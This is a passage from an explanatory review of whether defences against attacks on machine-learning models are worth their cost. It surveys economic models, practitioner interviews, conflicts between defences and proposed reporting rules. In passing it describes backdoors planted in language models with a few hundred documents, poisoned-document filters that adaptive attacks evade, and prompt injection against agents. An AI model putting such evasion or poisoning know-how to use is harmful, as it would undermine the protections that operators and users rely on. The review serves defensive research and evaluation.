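The operator's records would now show almost no attacks. If the operator put that low rate into the formula, they would decide to remove the defence, and the attacks would return. The correct value of *p* is the attack rate without the defence, which is hard to observe once the defence is running.

Samsinger and colleagues expect that in practice attackers spend little per attempt and seldom face a penalty. Attackers would then attack as often as they could, and whether a defence is worth its cost would depend on the largest share of inputs they can control. The researchers think this share could realistically be as low as 1%, which is too low to justify either of the defences they examined.

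Later work supports the assumption that attacks take little computation. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) found in large-scale experiments that the time needed to generate adversarial examples often grows only in proportion to the size of the task, which gives attackers a computing advantage over defenders. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, robustness and both sides' computation in 300 combinations of model, training and attack. They found that some attacks that need little computation, and that other researchers had dismissed as impractical, were worthwhile. They also concluded that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about the system, although this helps only while the details stay secret.

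Not every model of this kind includes lost accuracy. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) calculates the defender's payoff as the fall in attack success minus the cost of defending. It leaves out lost accuracy because clean accuracy was similar with and without the defence in its tests. The simplification is reasonable there, but applying it to the robust classifiers in the table would make most of them look much better than they are.

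### Rare but very large losses

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100. A company with $50 million in assets would not see them as equal, because the first could bankrupt it. It might sensibly pay more than $100 for a defence that removes the first risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

Losses from attacks are also likely to cluster, since an attacker can repeat a method that works. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition to approve invoices. Attackers used deepfakes to animate photographs of other people and obtained $77 million. If mistakes cost that much, even an attack rate far below 0.14% could justify a defence.

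The best defence in that case may have been something other than making the model robust. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints, or registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

### Do most companies need robust models?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models at present. They argue that an attacker who knows everything about a model has usually broken into the company already and has easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, for example, could alter the medical record instead of computing a subtle change to a scan. They consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company, and think that existing privacy techniques can largely counter attempts to extract training data. That leaves evasion by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model as the main realistic threat.

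They would reduce this threat with controls outside the model, such as requiring a credit card to register, limiting which requests the model answers, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. These controls lower *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose attacks make up 2% of inputs and cost ten times as much as ordinary mistakes. The average robust CIFAR-10 model would then be worthwhile, because it breaks even when attacks make up 1.4% of inputs. If a registration check stopped 90% of the attacks, their share would fall to about 0.2% and the robust model would no longer be worthwhile. However, some legitimate customers will give up rather than register.

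Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known attacks, some by criminals and others by researchers, and recommended robust machine learning for only two. In one, a misconfigured web service had exposed a facial recognition company's training data and code. In the other, researchers reverse engineered an antivirus product and found text that made malicious files look safe. Antivirus companies have to give their software to customers, so they cannot keep attackers from studying it.

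They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also advise other companies to plan for robustness in the long term, because attacking the model will become the easiest route as ordinary security improves.

The case for outside controls is convincing, but the argument about attack rates is weaker. Raff and colleagues say they estimated the likely values of *p* partly by judgement. They rate poisoning as unrealistic partly because an attacker who had to change a lot of data would find easier methods. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using only 250 documents. Raff and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which reveal changes made after the data is collected and labelled. Signatures do not help if a web page was already poisoned when the developer downloaded it, as Raff and colleagues partly acknowledge.

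The small number of confirmed attacks is also uncertain evidence that attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues found probable evasion attempts among phishing pages, which suggests that evasion is more common than the published cases imply. These attempts do not show that adversarial training is the right response, because they used simple tricks that a model trained to resist tiny pixel changes might not have stopped.

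Raff and colleagues' equations imply that a robust model is more beneficial when the standard model is more accurate, although they claim the opposite. With equal costs, the benefit is *pA* − *z*, which grows with the standard model's accuracy, *A*, because a more accurate model gives more correct answers that an attacker could make wrong.

This advice is sound for a company whose model faces few attacks and whose attackers can do little more harm than an ordinary mistake. It is much less reliable for most companies, because the attack rate at which a defence breaks even falls about a hundredfold when the cost of a successful attack rises a hundredfold. The best robust models now also lose much less accuracy than the average robust model.

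### Combining defences

An operator who adds a second defence should compare its cost with the protection it adds to the first. Suppose one defence stops 60% of attacks and another stops 50%, and each lowers clean accuracy by three points. If each attack has an independent chance of getting past each defence, the two together stop 80%, so the second adds only 20 points of protection. If a missed attack and an error on a clean input do equal harm, the second defence breaks even when 5.7% of inputs are attacks if it is used alone, but 13.0% if it is added to the first. It adds even less protection if both defences stop the same kinds of attack.

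Defences can also undermine each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two causes. A later defence may overwrite an earlier one's changes or remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, some developers plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark, to prove ownership if someone copies it. Adversarial training can suppress that backdoor.

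Their method, Def\Con, predicts conflicts between two defences without running them:

1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one reduces.

A simpler rule from earlier work says that defences are compatible only if they act at different stages. Duddu and colleagues compared this rule with Def\Con, which also predicts whether defences are compatible. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting combinations, so random guessing scores 50%. Def\Con scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones, while the simpler rule scored 40% and 36%. The new combinations were tested on only two sets of small images. Def\Con predicts only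 whether each defence still works, so an operator has to measure separately how much accuracy the model loses when the defences are combined.

The effect of combining defences on a language model can depend on their order and on the model. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of defences, one after the other, to six models. Each defence aimed to reduce harmful answers, leaks of memorised text, or stereotyping. In 57 of 144 cases, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the protection from the first. In 31 of those 57 cases it undid more than a tenth of the first defence's benefit, and in 10 it undid more than half.

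In one small Llama model, training on examples of safe and unsafe answers lowered the success rate of harmful prompts to 46.7%. Adding a second defence, which made the model forget selected text, raised it to 51.0%. When the same second defence followed adversarial training instead, the success rate fell from 29.5% to 25.9%. In 81 of the 144 cases, the second defence further reduced the risk that the first had targeted. Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so these counts do not show how often a given pair would conflict if someone repeated the training.

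Most combinations barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, so an operator who checked only general ability could miss the loss of protection. Even a single defence can increase a risk it was not designed to address. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such effects, cites evidence that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks and less fair. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) tests for similar side effects in language models. A full calculation would subtract any such increase in risk from the defence's benefit.

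### Ranking risks with FRAME

Operators who cannot estimate attack rates or costs may still want to know which attacks to worry about first. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a tool for this. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about how the system works, what a particular attacker could do and how much harm different failures would cause. FRAME then gives each type of attack a score from 0 to 10, based on:

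risk = feasibility × success rate × impact

The tool takes feasibility and impact from the questionnaire. It takes the success rate from published papers about similar attacks and systems, giving the closest matches the most weight. Shapira and colleagues tried the tool on six real systems, including an email security product, and report that its rankings agreed well with experts' analysis.

FRAME's scores are not probabilities, because it rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on its list gets the highest mark, even if that attack would be difficult in practice. The success rates are also uncertain, because a language model extracted them from the papers, and its accuracy score averaged 0.8 when the researchers checked 50 records. The printed formula for impact gives lower values for more serious harm, which contradicts its description, so anyone rebuilding the tool would need to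 correct it.

FRAME has no term for the cost of a defence, so it cannot show whether a defence is worth deploying. It can help an operator choose which attacks to examine first. The operator can then use the break-even formula to compare defences for those attacks.

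## Do missing figures keep practitioners from using defences?

Audits show that papers often leave out the figures an operator needs for the break-even formula, but they do not show that anyone left a defence unused for that reason. Interviews with practitioners also give little evidence of this. Many model builders did not know about the attacks, and others did not expect one or thought that protecting the model was somebody else's job.

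### Interviews with people who build models

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies leave their models undefended. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and offered $89 for a 90-minute interview. Applicants needed at least a year's experience building predictive models for a company or gathering data for such models. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. Interviewers first asked about each person's training and current project, and explained attacks on machine learning only in the last part of the interview.

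Three researchers analysed the transcripts in two rounds. In the first, two of them independently labelled each transcript with topics from the research questions, then met to resolve differences. In the second, they developed themes from what participants said. They stopped interviewing when no new themes appeared. Researchers can use this method to discover obstacles but not to measure how common they are, and the paper usually refers to "several participants" instead of giving a number.

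Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. Mink and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups. The last column of the table is an assessment of how much published cost figures could help with each group.

| Stage | What stood in the way | Could cost figures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about attacks | Courses, company training and project requirements rarely covered them, and research papers were hard to follow | Hardly |
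| Assessing the risk | Only one participant had tested a model against attacks, none monitored for them, and several misunderstood what attackers need | Only after someone has estimated the risk |
| Implementing a defence | Isolated teams, no assigned owner, short deadlines, tight budgets, lost accuracy and no familiar tools | Partly |

One participant, whose company let clients use its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples. In fact, an attacker can often make them just by sending queries. Someone with this belief would put the attack rate in the break-even formula close to zero, and no figure for the cost of a defence would then change the result.

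Costs came up mainly in the third group. One participant said short projects left "no time nor energy" for defences, but thought customers would accept lower accuracy if a threat could make the project collapse. Another said a bank would not accept it, because a bank loses money on mistakes, and the security staff would have to adapt instead. A data scientist at a defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year.

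These participants described costs as burdens, and none of those quoted asked for a figure that a paper had left out. A data scientist came closest, complaining that papers rarely discuss "the feasibility of using this in practice". The contractor could not have worked out how many specialists to hire from a table of running times.

Many participants wanted a defence inside software they already used. One would look for a Python package and another would check Google Cloud. No participant knew of any existing tools for testing or defending models, and one said that reproducing research results "is never straightforward".

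The sample may understate the demand for cost figures. The participants were 23 to 37 years old, and most were data scientists or engineers rather than managers. People in these jobs may never attend the meetings where people justify security budgets.

### Earlier evidence

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, 18 of them large. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried more about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

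The paper's best-known figure, the number of organisations that lacked the right tools, is 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the findings, which exclude three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. The introduction seems to count those three as lacking tools. Most organisations lacked them by either count, but "tools" could mean anything from a scanner to written guidance.

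One engineer in these interviews did ask for numbers. The engineer did not expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know "confidence levels and expected performance" and the worst possible outcome. The engineer was asking for robust accuracy and a description of failures, and did not mention how much a defence would reduce clean accuracy or how much computing it would need.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would do the most harm. Poisoning received ten of the 29 votes recorded for the 28 organisations, and ordinary adversarial examples received two. Much of the careful measurement of costs since then has focused on adversarial examples, so even complete figures for adversarial training would have covered an attack that few of these organisations considered the most harmful. The sample leaned towards security-sensitive fields and included no startups,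 and the interviews predate the widespread use of chatbots.

A later, larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), collected anonymous answers from 139 practitioners. About half rated their chance of being attacked in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high.

The researchers then tested what predicted the number of protective measures an organisation had. Past attacks, the estimated risk of a future one and experience with AI were statistically significant predictors, but the organisation's size was not. This fits the idea that people protect a system when they feel threatened, but it could also be that organisations with more safeguards notice more attacks. The count included documentation and incident response, so an organisation could score well without using any of the defences whose costs researchers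 measure.

Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often explained that outsiders could not reach their data. The cost of defences was not among their common reasons, but they had little cause to mention it because the question was about the attack. An earlier, open question is more informative. It asked about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' daily work, before the questionnaire had described any attack. Researchers labelled eight challenges as communicating risk, such as "convincing stakeholders of the risks", and four as trade-offs, such as the one between security and false positives. A few people were therefore already struggling with problems that better figures might ease.

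### People who know about protections but do not use them

In a more recent study of privacy, lack of awareness explains less about why defences go unused. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 and showed them a list of 19 protections. The developers were familiar with most of them, but few could name a real system that used the advanced ones. They commonly cleaned or anonymised data, and often saw more advanced methods as expensive, slow or damaging to a model's usefulness.

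The developers also found it hard to judge the protections. When asked which were least effective, they often gave no direct answer. Some participants favoured differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. But one had trouble measuring the privacy gained, and another had trouble finding an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness. This is the best support in any of the interviews for the view that better measurements would help people decide.

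Klymenko and colleagues asked what would make developers better prepared. Of the 25 participants, 14 mentioned regulations, standards or guidelines, 11 mentioned tools and testing systems, and 10 mentioned education. Better reporting in research papers was not a separate category, though a good testing tool would let developers measure costs on their own systems. The participants were highly educated, with 13 holding doctorates, and they saw the questions in advance, which may have made them seem better informed. European privacy law also gives them a reason to act that has no close equivalent for many attacks on models.

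In a much smaller study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals directly about the factors that influence adoption. Some were recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. The paper reports that 68% expected security practices to affect accuracy most, while 16% chose time and 16% overall performance. With 12 respondents, each accounts for about eight percentage points, and the reported figures correspond most closely to eight, two and two people. Among non-technical factors, respondents rated ethics highest, then convenience, then money, though people may understate the importance of money when ethics is the alternative. Even if practitioners expect a loss of accuracy, the survey does not show whether an exact figure would reassure them or put them off.

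Practitioners may also adopt an AI system before they have the safeguards they recommend. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who had experience with language models and worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. They widely recommended running models on the organisation's own computers, fine-tuning them and connecting them to trusted documents, but their organisations rarely did any of these. Many still wanted to adopt the models and cited pressure from competitors. These safeguards deal with unreliable answers as well as attackers, so they are only partly comparable to the defences in research papers.

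Sometimes the missing information has to come from a supplier. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 people in industry, participants said they could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they could not get that assurance from vendors. A cost table in a defence paper would not supply the evidence they needed about a product's security.

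### Why better figures could still matter

The lack of complaints about missing figures is weak evidence that the gaps do no harm, because people who have never compared two defences have had no reason to notice that the running times are missing. If training and assigned responsibility removed the earlier obstacles, more people would try to compare defences and find that they could not.

An average robust image classifier on the main CIFAR-10 test is 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than a similar undefended one, while the latest filter on Anthropic's chatbot flags 0.05% of queries. At the bank that would refuse any loss of accuracy, a manager who hears only that defences "reduce performance" cannot tell these cases apart and may reject both. An employee who wants to argue for the defence with the smaller loss needs to say how much money and computing it will take. If the paper gives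 no running time, the employee must install and test the defence before requesting a budget, but the request was meant to obtain the staff time for that work.

Missing figures might matter most to people these studies did not focus on, such as library maintainers and cloud providers. Mink and colleagues' participants wanted libraries and cloud platforms to include defences. In 2020, 10 of the 28 organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The maintainer of a popular library has to know what a defence costs before turning it on for every user. If missing figures led a few maintainers to leave a defence out, thousands of developers might go without it and not know why. This is plausible, but it was not tested in any of these interviews.

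More complete reporting could also reduce the use of defences. If most firms do not need robust models, as Raff and colleagues argue, accurate figures would often confirm a decision not to use a defence, and the operator would avoid an unnecessary expense. A low rate of use therefore does not by itself show that practitioners are making mistakes.

### Other explanations for unused defences

In the older studies, low perceived threat was a strong explanation for why practitioners did not use defences, but it seems weaker for language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) covers the August 2026 list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, even though they knew of relatively few incidents. But people who help rank security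 risks are probably more worried than most developers, and someone can consider an attack dangerous without expecting it to hit their own product.

A more convincing explanation for unused defences is that nobody is clearly responsible for them, which also makes cost figures of little use. Only one of Mink and colleagues' participants reported having a team dedicated to attacks on models. Others assigned the job to a security programmer, to web developers or to the owner of the company. Several data scientists did not know how other teams had collected or checked the data they used, although a defence against poisoning may require changes to both collection and checking.

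Requirements also influence practice. Participants learned what their projects, clients and compliance training demanded, which almost never covered attacks on models. Even the defence contractor's clients often did not ask for protection, so the team had to insist on it. Another participant had obtained certificates to convince large clients that the company took data privacy seriously. Clients' demands can evidently change practice, and this participant needed no new research to meet them.

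The remaining explanation is the work of integrating a defence, which overlaps with the problem of reporting. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examined four open-source agents and found that each had only some of the available security mechanisms. Security would improve without new research if each agent adopted the mechanisms the others already use, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the computer. But developers who see a protection in another agent still have to fit it into their own software and maintain it.

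Running time and clean accuracy do not measure the work of installing and maintaining a defence. A more useful record would include the hours installation took, the parts of the system that had to change and how often the defence needed attention afterwards. If papers reported this, operators could plan for some of what looks like an integration problem. Researchers could measure this work only by asking someone outside their team to install the defence, since its inventors already know how it works.

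The studies suggest that an ordinary company's use of defences depends more on whether someone is responsible for them and whether they are required than on whether figures are missing. Cost figures probably matter more to the smaller group of companies that already have a defence in mind and somebody responsible for choosing it.

### Is the obstacle a shortage of defences?

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) blames part of the lack of protection on researchers' incentives. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. In another 15 surveys for which the ratio could be calculated, it averaged 2.15 to one.

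The first ratio depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 lists contained 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.4 to one. Leaving out one survey of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out one survey of certified defences raises it to 1.9. The lists also include only papers that survey writers chose to cite. They are reasonable evidence that researchers have written more about attacks than about defences, but not of how much more.

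Zhang's explanation is more relevant to deployment than the count. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt, while keeping the system useful and efficient. Academics are also poorly placed to build defences into products, which is often a job for engineers in industry. Companies may keep their own defences secret, so the published literature probably understates how many are in use.

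Zhang also describes the opposing view, that the field needs better ways to put defences into practice rather than more defence papers. On this view, many defences go unused because they are hard to integrate, slow the system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. Zhang accepts that this may be right in some areas, but replies that protections known only inside companies do not help the rest of the field learn what works.

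Which side is right probably depends on the threat. The four open-source agents support the opposing view, because their developers could improve security with mechanisms that already exist. But defences against some threats do seem to be missing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 41 defences and found a lack of protection against attacks on availability, such as those that trap an agent in an endless loop. An operator worried about these attacks has few defences to compare, however well researchers report their costs.

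Both positions give researchers a reason to publish costs. New defences are more useful if operators can tell whether the costs are acceptable, and engineers who adapt old defences need to know where delays and errors arise. Zhang does not say which incentives would work, and neither a count of papers nor a list of obstacles shows how much more practitioners would use defences if reporting improved.

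### How to measure the effect of reporting

Interviews and surveys cannot isolate the effect of missing figures because they record what people remember and are willing to say. A developer may blame a lack of time for a decision that a manager made for other reasons. People who say they would use a better-documented defence may not do so when a deadline approaches. Above all, these studies did not compare similar practitioners who had different amounts of information about the same defences.

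Researchers could make that comparison with an experiment. They would recruit people responsible for a working model and give each a description of the same few defences, chosen to suit that model. A random half would also receive figures for each defence's loss of clean accuracy, false positive rate, running time and installation work, all compared with an undefended baseline. Three months later, the researchers would check whether each participant had tested or deployed a defence.

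If 10% of people would deploy a defence without the figures and 20% would with them, the experiment would need about 400 people, 200 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many as answered the 2022 survey. A second random split could give half of each group a ready-made software package, to test whether figures help only when the defence is easy to install, but detecting this would take even more people.

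The researchers should also check whether the figures improved decisions. They could use the break-even formula beforehand to judge which defences were worthwhile for each system. They would then count a decision as a success if the participant adopted a worthwhile defence or rejected one that wasn't.

The maintainers of a software library could test this more simply by adding cost figures to the documentation of a randomly chosen half of their defences and comparing how often users switched each one on. Users would see the figures while choosing a defence, but the test would miss anyone who did not open the documentation, and users who try a defence once may not keep it.

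## Which reporting rules have been proposed, and would they help?

Researchers have published rules for testing defences since at least 2018. The early rules cover whether a defence works, and most rules about its cost date from 2025 and 2026. Several of the newer rules require only a timer or one extra training run, yet following them would fill some of the largest gaps in published results.

### The 2019 checklist

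Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, put advice from a conference talk on a web page. The next year, Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a much longer checklist. Researchers at the time kept proposing defences that others soon broke, usually because the original tests were poor. Each item is on the list because the authors knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the mistake. The main items ask researchers to:

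- state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works
- test the complete defence with attacks adapted to it
- release the code and the trained model, with a one-line command that runs the defence on an input
- report clean accuracy and, for defences that refuse some inputs, results across a range of thresholds
- check that the attacks behave sensibly, for example that they always succeed when nothing limits the changes
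- describe every attack and its settings.

The checklist includes a request for code because two of its authors had helped to re-examine the ICLR 2018 defences, on a team that spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

The checklist has no item on the time or computing power a defence needs. It suggests attacking a similar model without the defence, but only to confirm the attack works. A paper can therefore follow every item without showing how much its defence reduces accuracy.

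Carlini and colleagues planned to update the list as common mistakes changed, but a copy of its repository records only the original version and a note on author order, added two days later.

### Measuring against an undefended system

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations for papers on backdoor defences, and two directly concern cost. One is to report how long the defence takes and compare this with the time without a defence, on identical hardware. They proposed it because few papers report execution time. Papers also often omit what the defence does when there is no backdoor, so the other recommendation is to report this, including the resulting clean accuracy.

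Other recommendations affect how far readers can trust the figures. Authors should repeat their experiments and report how much the results vary. If they tune their own defence, they should put the same effort into tuning the defences they compare it with. They should also test against simple attacks, because a defence that handles difficult attacks may still fail on easy ones. Compatibility Clustering, one of the defences tested, let through 93.8% of BadNets attacks on CIFAR-100, although BadNets is one of the oldest and simplest attacks.

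The recommendation on timing specifies a baseline, but the one on clean accuracy does not. *VanillaBench* proposes that every paper on robust image classifiers report the difference in clean accuracy from an undefended model. Bunzel, its author, gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. If the undefended model scores 86%, a company might accept the loss in exchange for robustness, but if it scores 94%, the robust model may be unusable.

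Bunzel thinks the figure is usually missing because researchers compare robust models with earlier ones. These researchers also tend to use different networks from those at the top of ordinary accuracy rankings, and some use extra training data, which makes it hard to choose a fair baseline.

The rule needs to specify that baseline, because authors could otherwise pick one that makes the accuracy gap look small. On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 points behind the best undefended model but only 9.5 points behind the median one. The median is a weak reference because the ranking includes models trained on only one or a few examples, with accuracy as low as 38.1%. Authors should therefore report the gap to both a matched undefended model and the best undefended model available.

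### A control that was never poisoned

Xu and colleagues take the recommendation on clean models further. They ask researchers to report the "tare" beside the usual accuracy loss, and to show gains as negative losses. The tare is the accuracy that an otherwise identical but never-poisoned model loses in the same repair. They proposed this rule after discovering the faulty training schedules in BackdoorBench. They also say that accuracy losses from different papers are not comparable unless each paper states how much clean data the repair used.

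The researchers credit Abad and colleagues with recommending a test without an attack. Machine unlearning, a related field, already has a similar control. Its researchers try to make a model forget selected training data, and they judge success by comparison with a model retrained without that data. But they measure any loss of usefulness against the model before unlearning.

Training a twin requires knowing which examples were poisoned, so only the researchers who planted the backdoor can train one. Xu and colleagues therefore offer TARE-Z, which replaces the twin with an independently trained clean model that has the same architecture and recipe. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, the substitute's accuracy after repair differed from the twin's by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For the other four repairs, the average difference was 1.58 to 6.79 points, too large for a single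 substitute to be useful.

Even the smaller errors can matter, because the BadNets twin lost only 0.13 points in fine-tuning. Researchers can check in advance whether they have enough models by repairing two or three clean ones. If the results vary by more than the drop they want to measure, the researchers need more models.

Some services explain a model's answers, for instance by listing the features that mattered most, and attackers can use these explanations to learn about the training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of such privacy attacks. They recommend testing each attacker with and without the explanations, while keeping the rest of the threat model fixed. Many studies had also changed the attack method, so readers could not tell how much the explanations helped the attacker.

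### Rules for filters

Kumar and Sahaym propose six rules for filters that remove poisoned documents before a language model reads them:

1. Describe how the poisoned test documents differ from clean ones, including how often they contain the user's question word for word and how much their lengths differ.
2. Remove these giveaways in at least two separate tests, and report the tests that make no difference as well as those that do.
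3. Report the share of poison missed and the false positive rate at the threshold that an operator would use. If the filter outputs probabilities, also report how accurate they are when attacks are as common as in the test.
4. State how many different scores the filter produces.
5. Compare filters at the same false positive rate, or state how much harm each kind of mistake does.
6. If a changed document gets past the filter, check that the search still finds it and that it still contains the attacker's claim.

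The first, third and fifth rules respond to tests that were too easy and to papers that gave no false positive rate. The fourth responds to a less obvious problem. If nearly all documents score close to 0 or 1, almost any threshold gives the same decisions, so the test can't show that one threshold is better than another. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting the threshold in 26 combinations of attack and document collection. In 12 of those combinations, all three gave identical decisions on every document.

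The second rule would have prevented a mistake in an early draft of the paper that proposed it. A filter that measures the predictability of text stopped catching poisoned documents when ordinary text was added to them, and the draft attributed this to the extra length. But the filter caught every document again when the same amount of text was added with its words shuffled, so the content of the added text had caused the failure.

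For systems that can decline to answer, He proposes reporting the refusal rate and clean accuracy beside every attack success rate. The proposal follows from experiments in which an assistant for building regulations stopped attacks mostly by refusing questions. He also calculates accuracy once with refusals counted as wrong and once using only the questions the assistant answered. For systems with several defences, He recommends testing every combination, because the layers in the assistant interacted so strongly that nobody could work out what each contributed.

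### Rules for comparing methods

Pan and Yao report robust accuracy together with training time and peak GPU memory. They were responding to public rankings in which methods use different networks and training schedules, and sometimes hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A method may therefore rank first because it used more resources.

Using the same network, schedule and data makes training methods easier to compare, but it rules out some of the best ways to build a robust model, such as adding synthetic images. Adding the missing undefended model would take only about an hour for three runs on CIFAR-10, based on the earlier estimate of ordinary training time.

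Attacks need similar checks because a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which gives each attack the same budget of forward and backward passes and scores how close it comes to the best results of all the attacks combined, with 100% meaning that it matches them. On CIFAR-10, the well-known attack APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Authors should therefore name the implementation they used as well as the attack, and check it against the original.

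### A combined reporting table

The table below combines these proposals and does not appear in any of the sources. The last column applies it to the filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. A dash means the figure is in neither the paper's main comparison of defences nor its statement of limitations.

| What to report | Who asks for it | Kumar and Sahaym's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | Carlini and colleagues | Can add documents with any text, can query the system and knows how the filter works |
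| Protection against a standard attack | Carlini and colleagues | Misses 0% of poisoned documents in a medical collection |
| Protection against an adaptive attack | Carlini and colleagues | Misses 97.7% of poisoned documents |
| Clean accuracy, or false positive rate at the threshold in use | Carlini and colleagues; Kumar and Sahaym | Removes 2.6% of clean documents |
| Accuracy on the whole task, with and without the defence | *VanillaBench*; He | — |
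| Results when there is no attack | Abad and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | — |
| Running time with and without the defence, on the same machine | Abad and colleagues | 11.9 ms and 0.014 ms per query, on a named processor |
| Training or set-up time | Pan and Yao | 22 minutes without a GPU |
| Peak memory | Pan and Yao | — |
| Repeated runs and how much they vary | Abad and colleagues | Five runs, all with the same calibration documents |

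Every row should describe the same version of the defence with the same settings. Otherwise, an author could report the protection from a strict version and the false positive rate from a lenient one, much as the summary of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did.

The adaptive attack exposes a weakness in this filter. Someone who saw only the results for the standard attack, the false positive rate and the running time would think the filter was excellent.

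The dash for results without an attack also matters because the filter might remove more or less than 2.6% of clean documents when none are poisoned, which is the normal situation for most users. The researchers measured that figure on collections that contained poison, and some of the filter's features depend on the other documents the search returned.

Filled in completely, the table would supply most of what the break-even formula needs from a paper.

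### What official documents ask for

Official documents mostly call for information on whether a system is protected and how well it performs, not on the cost of each protection. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes measures against poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the computing resources the system needs.

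These figures describe the finished system, so in the invented road-sign example, a provider could state that the defended classifier is 91% accurate without mentioning that it was 95% accurate before the defence was added. A buyer can use the 91% to compare two products, but an operator who can switch the defence off needs both numbers.

The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. European standards bodies have been drafting harmonised standards to add technical detail to Article 15. A provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so providers have a strong reason to follow one. A requirement to report results with and without each main protection would suit such a standard.

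Other official documents have less legal force. The baseline requirements from ETSI, a European standards organisation, set out thirteen principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. They include assessing threats, testing and keeping records, but none is specifically about measuring the cost of a protection. ISO/IEC 27090 offers only guidance on security threats to AI systems, so any measurement it recommends is optional.

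The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. Following its advice to measure properties such as accuracy and robustness together would show when a defence improves one but worsens another.

Any legal test of robustness also depends on the quality of the attack it uses. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a poor evaluation may be invalid. A system could pass a test that uses the weak version of APGD and fail one that uses the strong version.

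### Do timings go out of date?

A running time in seconds becomes less informative once faster hardware appears. The ratio of the running time with the defence to the time without it should stay useful for longer, but it depends on which steps are timed. Kumar and Sahaym's filter takes about 850 times as long as letting every document through, because letting documents through takes almost no time. If the language model then needed two seconds to write an answer, the filter would add only about 0.6% to the user's wait. Authors should therefore time a complete request and report both the seconds and the ratio.

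Operation counts, such as the ninefold figure for a step of adversarial training, stay valid even longer because they do not depend on the processor.

Accuracy baselines have also gone out of date slowly. According to *VanillaBench*, the best accuracy of an undefended model on CIFAR-10 was 99.37% in 2019 and has been 99.50% since 2020. On ImageNet it rose from 87.5% in 2019 to 91.0% in 2022. The accuracy gap between a defended model and the best undefended model should therefore be reported with a date, whereas the gap to an undefended model with the same architecture and training recipe does not change when better models appear.

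### Can small groups afford the experiments?

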